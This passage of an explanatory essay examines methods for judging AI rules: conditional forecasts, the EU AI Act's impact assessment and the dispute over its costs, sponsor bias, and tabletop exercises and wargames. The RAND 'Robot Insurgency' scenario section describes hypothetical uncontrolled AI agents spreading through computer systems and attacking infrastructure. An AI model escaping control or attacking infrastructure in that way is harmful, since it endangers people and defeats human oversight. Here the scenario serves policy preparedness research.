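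FutureSearch asks only about decisions that meet four conditions: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Grants often meet all four, but laws usually don't, because many people vote on them and a legislature can pass next year what it rejected this year. FutureSearch says it has not fixed its own example about the pause. It bases the four conditions on its experience with forecasts that went wrong, not on a controlled test.

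A question about a close vote comes nearer to meeting the conditions. For the consent rule, researchers could ask: "The bill is one vote short, and one senator is undecided. How much will people lose to cloned-voice calls next year if the senator votes yes, and how much if the senator votes no?" The two futures are identical until the vote, so the forecaster has no reason to imagine a wave of fraud in only one of them.

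Nobody can fully score the answers, because the senator votes only one way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets round this by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue. They can then score forecasts against what happens in the altered game, whereas nobody can observe the effects of a law that did not pass.

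This could reveal which forecasters understand cause and effect. So far Lee and colleagues have tried only two changes, and they describe the results as a demonstration. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting their behavior may not carry over to opponents who adapt, such as fraudsters trying to get around a consent check.

AI systems may make such forecasts cheap enough to produce for every bill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several were statistically level with superforecasters on general questions by July 2026, although the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke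 to thought the best human forecasters were still ahead on conditional questions, and expected AI systems to improve gradually.

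## Regulatory impact assessments and the effect of sponsors

Before a government proposes a major rule, its officials usually have to publish a regulatory impact assessment, which forecasts what the rule will cost and achieve. One advantage over an expert panel's forecast is that officials show their working, so a reader can change an assumption and see how the answer changes. The best-documented AI case is the EU AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it published its assessment along with the study behind the cost figures and its own reviewers' criticisms.

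### The four steps

Officials begin by defining the problem. For the AI Act, the Commission described risks to people's safety and fundamental rights, and gaps in enforcing existing law. It conceded that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, partly because nobody had a system for monitoring such harm.

They then set out options and a baseline, their estimate of what will happen if they do nothing. The Commission compared five options and chose the fourth in the table below. "High-risk" uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loan applications.

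| Option | Highest yearly compliance cost by 2025 | Cost of outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, depending on take-up | None |
| Separate rules for particular uses as problems arise | No estimate | No estimate |
| Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| The same, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | The same, or up to €3 billion if many firms join | Slightly above €100 million |
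| Mandatory requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The baseline affects every number in the table. The Commission left possible national laws out of the baseline, although it expected member states to pass their own AI laws if the EU did not act, and expected those laws to cost companies a similar amount or more. If it was right, the AI Act added less cost than the table shows. It also added less protection, because the national laws would have prevented some of the same harm.

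Third, officials estimate the costs and benefits of each option. Last, they submit the draft to reviewers. At the Commission, the reviewer is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that can send an assessment back.

### From the cost of one system to a total for Europe

The Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate the costs. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) started with an imaginary average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, such as filling in documents and checking data, and took the time for each task from standard tables that the German government uses. The tasks added up to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. They added €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800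 for a fifth of an employee's time. The total was €29,277, or 17 percent of the cost of developing the system.

They tested these estimates in workshops with experts. They had used the same €32 wage to estimate the cost of outside checks, and most of the experts said it was too low for people who work on AI. Doubling the wage would add another €10,977 to the cost of each system.

To get a total for Europe, the researchers took a market forecast that EU spending on AI would reach €66 billion in 2025 and divided it by €170,000, which gives about 390,000 systems. At €29,277 each, compliance would cost €11.4 billion a year. They then made two deductions:

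- Companies already do some of the required work and would get faster at the rest, so the researchers took off 36 percent. They derived this figure from how heavily each sector uses data, after assuming that no company could avoid more than half the cost.
- The requirements would cover only high-risk systems, and the researchers assumed that these were 10 percent of the total.

This left €726 million. Outside checks on the high-risk systems would cost about the same, bringing the total to roughly €1.45 billion in 2025.

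The next table changes one assumption at a time in the €726 million figure.

| Assumption | Value in the study | Changed to | Yearly cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU spending on AI | €66 billion | €32 billion, the lower market forecast | €347 million |
| Saving from work that companies already do | 36% | None | €1.14 billion |
| Share of systems that are high-risk | 10% | 5% | €363 million |
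| Share of systems that are high-risk | 10% | 35% | €2.5 billion |
| Share of systems that are high-risk | 10% | 100% | €7.3 billion |

The high-risk share affects the total most, and it was also the number with the least evidence behind it. Renda and colleagues wrote that the proportion was unknown and would depend on how the law defined high risk, which legislators had not yet decided. The total also depends on the cost of developing an average system. If that were €340,000 and the compliance cost per system stayed the same, there would be half as many systems and the total would halve.

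Total compliance costs can also be low because companies choose not to make regulated systems. Some of the companies that the researchers interviewed said they might do this. Customers would then lose the benefits of those systems.

The Commission's own estimate was lower than the one it had commissioned from Renda and colleagues. It left out the €10,733 for making systems accurate and robust, reasoning that a company has to do this anyway to sell a working product. It counted human oversight separately, as a cost for the organisations that use AI. This left about €10,000, from which it deducted a third for work that companies already do. The result was €6,000 to €7,000 per system, about a third of the €18,629 that Renda and colleagues had reached for 2025 after their own deduction. Multiplying by a high-risk share of 5 to 15 percent then gave the €100 million to €500 million in the table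 of options.

Each of these choices is defensible, though the Commission also deducted for work companies already do after it had removed the largest item of that work. The Commission argued that even its own figure was too high, because makers of high-risk systems have to be more careful than the average company.

### What the reviewers objected to

The Board rejected the first draft in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the draft did not explain exactly what the options were or why officials had dropped some of them. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the systems the law would cover, or whether those costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board also told the officials to define success and explain how they would measure it.

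It passed the second draft in March 2021, but still complained that the officials had neither justified the cost figures nor given their sources. It asked them to explain where and why their costs differed from those in the supporting study. The officials published the derivation in the final version, so readers can follow each deduction.

The Board attached a summary of costs and benefits to its opinion. The listed costs are €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements, €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight, and €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside check. The main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, is marked "Not quantifiable", as is the benefit of having more useful AI applications. Officials described greater trust and wider use of AI as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that they would need much more data or many more assumptions to calculate them.

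The assessment gives no figure for the Act's benefits, and a sound one would have been hard to produce. Nobody has a good price for a wrongful rejection by a hiring algorithm, and an invented price would have made the assessment look more rigorous without improving it. But without a figure for benefits, the assessment can't show that the Act would do more good than harm. It is evidence only about whether the Act's adopters would accept the cost, which is one part of the definition of a rule that works.

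Officials who can't estimate a rule's benefit can still calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose that consent checks on voice-cloning software would cost companies $3 million a year, and that people lose $100 million a year to cloned-voice calls. The rule would break even if it prevented 3 percent of those losses. A legislator may not know whether the checks would prevent 20 or 40 percent, but can probably judge whether they would prevent at least 3. For the AI Act, officials would calculate how many wrongful rejections, unfair loan decisions or injuries the law must prevent each year to justify a cost of a few hundred million euros.

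Estimating benefits in numbers can also cause problems, as the European Commission found with the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that the Board rejected the first draft in January 2026, partly because its ratios of benefits to costs were "not plausible". The Board rejected the second draft too. Officials had admitted that some of their assumptions were arbitrary, such as the market share that European companies would gain, and the Board thought these assumptions were driving the results. A second rejection is normally final unless officials get political backing to continue. They submitted a third draft at the end of April, which the Board passed, but it asked them to include the cost of moving to new cloud providers in the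 main totals.

The Board is willing to say no, unlike most respondents in the GovAI survey. But readers learn little from a final pass, because officials can revise a draft until it passes. The Board also judges the quality of the analysis, so a careful analysis of a bad rule would pass. Readers learn more from the objections in the first rejection, especially those the Board repeats later.

### €31 billion or €2.4 billion

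In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the AI Act would cost far more. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would drop by almost 20 percent. The press release described this as "working from the Commission's own impact assessment".

Most of the numbers came from the supporting study. Renda and colleagues had forecast €182 billion of AI spending in the EU between 2021 and 2025, and 17 percent of this is €31 billion. CEPS, the think tank that had led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this calculation skips both deductions. It applies the full cost of compliance to every AI system in Europe and assumes that companies currently meet none of the requirements. CEPS called the result incorrect and misleading.

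The table gives the five-year cost under different assumptions, using the study's higher forecast of AI spending.

| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Companies start from nothing | Companies already do part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

The two sides differed by a factor of 13, and a factor of 10 came from the share of systems covered. Mueller agreed that this share was the main point of dispute, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). He argued that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary. He told Tech Monitor that the sectors in which the Act lists high-risk uses make up about 35 percent of the economy, and that regulators could add to the list later. The Commission and CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors.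 In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides who is admitted, but not every program a school runs.

CEPS is right that the €31 billion figure is wrong, because it treats every AI system as high-risk. But the lower figure is based on a guess. A fairer summary of the evidence in 2021 would have been that the requirements would cost between €1 billion and €9 billion over five years if 5 to 35 percent of AI systems were high-risk, not counting outside checks.

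The dispute also concerned small companies. Mueller wrote that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to bring one high-risk product to market. This figure combines the study's highest cost for a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its own products), about €330,000, with the €71,400 a year needed to maintain it. The Commission objected that this was the maximum for a company of 100 people with no such system. For a company of 50, Renda and colleagues had estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, which is lower but still enough to deter a start-up.

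The Commission had left the cost of setting up these systems out of its own totals because it thought most of the companies concerned already had them. Haataja and Bryson analysed the estimates in August 2021 and criticised the Commission for dropping some of the cost categories that its supporting study had included, and the Center for treating the study and the Commission's assessment as one document.

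All these numbers for small companies also rest on one expert and a very small survey, which was a sensible way to get figures quickly but is limited evidence. Renda and colleagues took the numbers from two interviews with a specialist in health software at Philips, the electronics company. They then showed them to a workshop, where 6 of the 11 people who responded thought they were the most realistic estimates.

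The most useful exchange was about what companies already do. The Commission's spokesperson told Tech Monitor that competition already forces companies to make their systems robust and accurate. Mueller answered that, if so, the law is hardly necessary. The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights can't depend on the goodwill of companies.

Mueller was right that officials conducting any impact assessment must assume the same level of existing good practice when they estimate costs as when they estimate benefits. If a company already tests its hiring software for bias, a rule requiring the test costs it nothing and prevents no harm. All the benefit comes from companies that don't run the test, and they bear the full cost. Because the Commission gave no figure for benefits, readers couldn't check whether it had used the same assumption for both.

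### Who paid for the estimates

The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past year. The list is current, and the donors in 2021 may have been somewhat different. Companies that sell AI in Europe have an interest in high estimates of what European rules cost.

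The Commission paid for the study by CEPS and the consultancies. It had a law to propose, so it would benefit from a low figure. CEPS, which led the study, also takes money from industry. It has about 170 members from many industries and associations, some of which would benefit from a high figure. CEPS's *Independence of research* states that no single corporate donor provides more than 2.5 percent of its income and that funders can't determine its findings.

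The two sides reached different totals by choosing different rows and columns from the same study. In the Center's next estimate, *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) instead argued that the draft Act defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. If they were right, the Act would have covered more spending than any figure in the study, whatever share of it was high-risk. Their point about the draft was fair, but a think tank with different donors might have looked instead for harms that the Commission had missed.

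### How large sponsor effects are

Nobody has measured the sponsor effect in AI policy because there are too few studies, but medical researchers have measured it many times. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The reviewers found no explanation in the usual flaws, such as poor randomisation. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often.

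*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that, among the trials with industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by companies alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Companies may choose to fund trials of products that they have good reason to think will succeed, which would raise these percentages without any bias in the research.

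Economic models of treatments are a closer parallel to impact assessments, because they rely more on assumptions and less on measurement. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* describes a *BMJ* study of 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses. Of the industry-sponsored analyses, 78.7 percent found that a treatment cost less than the commonly used threshold of $50,000 for each year of healthy life it added, compared with 65.4 percent of the others.

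Public bodies may favour their own policies too. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, compared research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Papers by central bank staff reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, worried that the statistical method might have distorted the comparison, and Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*. Although the size and reliability of the gap are disputed, it is a reason not to assume that a government department is a neutral judge of its own proposal.

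An effect of this size makes a good result from a sponsored trial weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all treatments work, and that independent trials give good results for 80 percent of the treatments that work and 30 percent of those that don't. Then 55 percent of independent trials give good results, and a good result has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If sponsored trials give good results 1.27 times as often, 70 percent of them do. That could mean 90 percent for treatments that work and 50 percent for the rest, which would lower the likelihood ratio of a good result to 1.8.

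An unfavourable result is stronger evidence when it comes from a sponsored trial. In the same example, an unfavourable result is 0.29 times as likely for a treatment that works as for one that doesn't if the trial is independent, and 0.2 times as likely if it is sponsored.

Two results in the AI Act dispute seem to go against the interests of their funders. The study that the Commission paid for put the cost of a new quality management system at up to €330,000. That figure was unwelcome to the Commission, so it is unlikely to be inflated. A think tank with technology companies among its donors put the direct cost of compliance at no more than 17 percent of AI spending. Mueller added that there would be further costs, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe, but did not estimate them.

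### California's rules on automated decisions

Officials in California faced the same problem with coverage. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and companies' use of automated systems for important decisions about people, such as hiring. It estimated that the direct cost to businesses would be about $3.5 billion in the first year. Unlike the Commission, the agency also estimated the benefits, at $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036.

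Those benefits came mainly from preventing cybercrime, which can be priced because companies know roughly what a breach costs them. They are weak evidence about the value of the rules on automated decisions. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that regulating hiring software would pay for itself many times over, even though the cybersecurity audits accounted for nearly all of the estimated benefits.

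After businesses objected, the agency narrowed the rules in 2025 to cover only systems that replace human decisions or come close to it, dropping those that only help people decide. The news site CalMatters reported that the agency's estimate of the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules then fell from $834 million to $143 million, and that the agency expected 90 percent of the businesses originally covered to be exempt. As in Europe, most of the cost depended on what the rule covered. Narrowing the rule also removed whatever protection it would have given people at those businesses, but the agency had not estimated that protection separately, so the change appeared in the calculation almost entirely as a saving.

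### How past estimates compared with actual costs

Researchers can check an impact assessment once the rule has been in force for some years. The best-known check, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000), compared cost estimates with later evidence for 28 rules, mostly American rules on the environment and workplace safety. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3.

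The reason for these errors affects how far a reader should mark down official cost estimates. For most kinds of rule, estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. The mistakes were more often about quantity, because officials had the baseline wrong or fewer firms complied than they had assumed. A rule that companies ignore costs less but also does less good, so Harrington and colleagues warned that officials may have overestimated the benefits as well. Officials consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, partly because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

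The White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and to overestimate benefits more. Harrington re-examined the evidence in 2006 and found that the two errors roughly cancelled out, so the ratio of benefits to costs was not clearly biased. All these reviews share a selection effect, because they include only rules that someone studied afterwards, and researchers may prefer rules whose costs were controversial.

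Officials can also leave a cost out of an assessment. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the Commission's assessment of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, counted only what companies would save by having one law across Europe instead of many, and did not estimate what they would spend on compliance. In its assessment of the AI Act, the Commission cited a survey in which 40 percent of small and medium-sized companies had spent more than €10,000 on complying with the GDPR in its first year, and 16 percent more than €50,000.

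For AI rules, this record suggests trusting the estimated cost per system more than the estimated total. The total also depends on how many systems a definition will cover and how many of their makers will comply, which are much harder to estimate than something familiar like the time it takes to write a technical file.

### The AI Act's forecast and what happened

The Commission forecast costs of €100 million to €500 million for 2025. The main requirements for high-risk systems were still not in force at the end of that year, so the law had not yet compelled anyone to pay these costs, and it had not delivered its benefits either. Companies had probably spent something on preparing, but the estimate for the year was too high. Harrington and colleagues had found that estimates for older rules were too high for the same reason.

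Part of the delay was legislative. Renda and colleagues had assumed the Act would take effect in 2022, but it entered into force in August 2024, with most of the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the rest a year later. Preparations then fell behind. In the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, officials reported that countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce it and the organisations that would check products. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also missing. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes the head of an association of testing companies, who said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Until they named them, no organisation could get official permission to check high-risk systems.

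The European Parliament adopted the delay on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products covered by the EU's sectoral safety laws. The deadline for countries to set up their regulatory sandboxes also moved to August 2027.

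The Commission could have foreseen some of this from the study it paid for, in which Renda and colleagues warned in 2021 that qualified organisations to check AI products were in extremely short supply and that experts expected the standards to take several years. The Commission's assessment assumed that standards would make compliance easy and that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to enforce the law. It estimated the cost of an enforcement system but not the chance that the system would be ready.

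That omission is easy to make, because the usual format of an impact assessment has a column for costs and a column for benefits but none for the probability that each step will happen on time. Suppose officials had judged that there was a 60 percent chance of having the standards ready by August 2026, and a 70 percent chance of having enough authorities and checking organisations. If the two were independent, the chance of starting on schedule would have been 42 percent. Legislators could then have tied the start date to the standards from the beginning, which is roughly what the Commission proposed in 2025. (Parliament replaced this with the fixed dates.)

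The amending law had no impact assessment of its own. The Commission said that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options officials "could meaningfully" test and compare. It relied mainly on internal analysis and published a staff paper with its reasoning, the views of companies and organisations it had consulted, and an estimate that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million. Francine Cunningham, a regulatory specialist at the law firm Bird & Bird, told Euronews that the process bypassed the usual assessments and consultations, but the Commission had held several consultations in 2025.

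The claim that there was nothing to compare is hard to accept, because officials could have compared a delay of six months with one of sixteen, or a delay for every high-risk system with one only for the systems that still lacked a standard. Each option would have harmed people whom the high-risk rules are meant to protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, gave the example of someone refused a loan because of a biased AI model. But the Commission had said in 2021 that the benefits of protecting such people were not quantifiable, so in 2025 there was no figure for the harm that sixteen months without that protection would do, and the only amounts in euros were the savings.

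## Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a better way than an impact assessment to find out whether officials could use a rule when something goes wrong. People playing ministers, regulators or company directors may discover that no law lets them demand the information they need, or that the authority they want to phone doesn't exist yet.

Political scientists use wargames, which are closely related to tabletop exercises, to study events that are rare or hard to observe (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, 2022). The effects of a rule that nobody has adopted are also hard to observe.

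### How an exercise runs

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and need no preparation from the players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of them. The researchers wrote a scenario set 12 to 18 months ahead and invited at least ten people to each run, choosing them for their careers and knowledge. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

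In the first turn, an expert briefed the players on a cyberattack that had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players questioned the expert, discussed options prepared by their fictional staff, and recommended a response to the president. In the second turn, set one week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer systems. The players chose a new response and looked back at their earlier one. Some groups then discussed what could have prevented the crisis.

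Notetakers recorded the discussion. Afterwards, analysts compared the notes from the four runs and wrote an after-action report. It covers the judgments that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wanted someone to write in advance.

### Exploring a problem or testing a plan

RAND's exercise gave players a problem but no rule to apply, and the researchers learned which responses the players chose. Officials who have a draft rule can instead give players the text and see where it fails.

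| | Exploring a problem | Testing a plan |
|---|---|---|
| What players receive | News that fraud with cloned voices has tripled | The same news, and the text of the consent rule for voice-cloning software |
| What the facilitator asks | What would you do? | How would you use this rule to stop it? |
| What researchers learn | Which powers and information players want | Where the rule let them down |

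Most published AI exercises explore problems, so they are evidence about what rules should cover, not about whether any particular rule works.

Officials can also test a plan without players by checking it against a series of scenarios, a method commonly called *wind-tunnelling*. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes a version that checks universities' published rules against AI that helps a student with a task, then AI that does the task on request, then AI that does it unprompted. This takes few resources and can expose a missing provision, but it can't show how people would behave under pressure.

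### Three governments and a misused model

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec) ran tabletop exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results.

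Each session had 15 to 20 officials, who played members of the Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

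The officials lacked several things they needed:

- **Agreed thresholds.** Nobody had decided in advance how serious attacks must be to count as a national crisis, so officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.
- **Independent technical capacity.** They could not assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.
- **Fast channels to allies.** International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Officials also debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries.
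- **A list of weak points.** Without an earlier review of how exposed critical systems were, they could not decide which to protect first.

These gaps are useful to anyone drafting a rule. A law that requires developers to report "serious" incidents, for example, could cause the same debate about thresholds inside every company. But all three sessions used the same scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had written three scenarios. The officials all played one government, so the slow negotiations presumably came from the scenario or their own experience, not from bargaining with people playing the allies. One organiser, the UK AI Security Institute, also had an interest in one of the findings, because it is the kind of independent technical body the officials wanted.

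### RAND's 52 runs

Rich Girven of RAND reports that the American series has reached 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

Besides the report on the robot scenario, RAND has published Predd, Chessen and Smith's (2025) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' (2026) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

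| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then an American company says it has built it | Ways to check technical claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents that nobody controls attack machines and infrastructure | Ways to identify the attacker, analyse AI models quickly and keep infrastructure running |
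| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, and others race to build similar weapons | Early warning of new diseases, and monitoring of who is acquiring the weapons |

Across these scenarios, players wanted better ways to find out what an AI system could do or who was behind an event. The European officials also had difficulty finding this out. This is the series' most useful finding for lawmakers, because a rule that depends on a company's own account of its model will leave officials with the same difficulty.

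The recommendations were much less stable because they depended on what players believed. In the robot scenario, players who blamed China wanted to prepare for war with it, while players who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help. In Two Moonshots, players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Different players could therefore have produced a different recommendation from the same scenario.

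Like endorsement surveys, the lists of what players wanted don't show which items matter most to them. The report on the robot scenario lists seven capabilities and five plans, but players didn't have to choose which to drop. RAND could give players a budget that covers only three of the twelve, which would reveal their priorities much as a forced-choice question does.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

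Everyone in RAND's exercises is on the same side, but Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018, has opposing teams. Two usually play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. All of them are trying to build extremely powerful AI. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy moves and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

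*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons that three facilitators drew from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, companies generally raced each other, and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments made policy slowly, mostly in reaction to events. The facilitators list the theft of other teams' models or research secrets among the most common events. When one side was about to win the race, the other often used military force to stop it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but deception was common even when they signed agreements.

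These patterns suggest questions for anyone drafting a rule, such as whether a regulator could tell if a company was neglecting safety internally. The patterns are weak evidence about how often real companies would neglect it. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the consequences of each move, and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the lessons are based on memory.

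The players also had to imagine people very unlike themselves. Most were European or North American and more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "China" tended to take safety seriously, they are mostly describing how Western players imagined China. They acknowledge all of these limits.

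The game's designers made AI advance faster than their median forecasts to challenge players' assumptions, but real progress then came closer to the game than to the forecasts. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" of options for governing advanced AI. This would have been the part most relevant to testing rules, but the paper leaves out the games that used it.

### Do players decide as real decision makers would?

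The best evidence comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, who had students act out eight real disputes. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) covers a nurses' pay dispute, a takeover battle between telephone companies, and a 1975 quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, among others. The students worked from descriptions with the names disguised and played the parties until they reached a decision. Other students and 23 experts in game theory (the mathematics of strategic decisions) read the same descriptions and picked the most likely outcome from a list.

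| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Students who only read the description | 31% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students who played the roles | 62% |

The role-plays were right 90 percent of the time for the water dispute but only 29 percent for a protest by Dutch artists. When Green combined the role-plays of each dispute into a single forecast, the forecast was correct for seven of the eight disputes.

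Some writers of the descriptions knew what had happened and may have hinted at it. But the students who only read the descriptions had the same hints and did barely better than chance, so playing the roles must have added something. People do not expect role-playing to work this well. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess the success rates, and their median guess was 40 percent for role-playing and 50 percent for game theorists. An earlier paper, Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played the managers of rival firms. They ignored the result because it was so far from their own beliefs about the market, but a manager later said that it had predicted what happened.

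Suppose a dispute has three possible outcomes, and a role-play reaches the true one 62 percent of the time, with its misses split evenly between the other two. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.3, because the role-play is that many times as likely to reach the true outcome as either false one. That is much better than an expert's endorsement, but it applies only to one decision by a few parties who are bargaining with each other. This includes whether a large AI developer would obey an order to withdraw a model, but not how thousands of small firms would respond to a consent rule over several years.

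Green's results also may not apply to the European and RAND exercises, because their players were all on the same side. Green's students bargained with opponents who had different goals and could refuse. If that bargaining is what makes role-playing accurate, an exercise without opponents loses much of the benefit.

Expertise seems to matter less than organisers assume, at least for forecasting. Game theorists with more than five years' experience were right 29 percent of the time, and those with less were right 38 percent. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also found no apparent effect of expertise, although the experts had expected one. It found that people who based their forecasts on similar past conflicts were right 45 percent of the time. But these results compare forecasters, and Green's role-players were all students, so the studies can't show whether senior officials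 would have played the roles better. Officials may still be worth inviting because they know which powers they have.

### Do results repeat between groups?

A single run shows one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. RAND ran its robot scenario four times with very different groups, which allows a rough check on how much the results depend on the participants. One group had 11 current or former government officials and no analysts, while another had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one official. All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines, restore infrastructure from backups and open a private channel to China, so the broad reactions did not depend on seniority. This is only modestly reassuring, because every group heard the same briefing and the researchers made small changes to the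 scenario between runs.

The details varied more. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and only one group noticed that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks that officials needed to coordinate a response. If one group in four spots a particular flaw, four runs have a 68 percent chance of finding it and ten have a 94 percent chance.

Researchers can also randomly assign groups to different versions of a scenario. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who faced a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The study varied whether a new AI weapon was accurate, whether its crew was well trained, and whether China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were. Only China's intentions had a detectable effect on the teams' decisions.

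The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of a weapon's accuracy. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 28 percentage points in how often teams choose an action. Finding no effect therefore does not mean that experts ignore accuracy.

Exercises would be easier to repeat with language models as players, and Lamparth and colleagues had three models play the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The newer GPT-4 did so for only 10 actions, and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated players hardly disagreed with one another, and telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Current models may do better, but anyone who wants to replace officials with models should repeat the comparison first.

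### Does the scenario's author fix the outcome?

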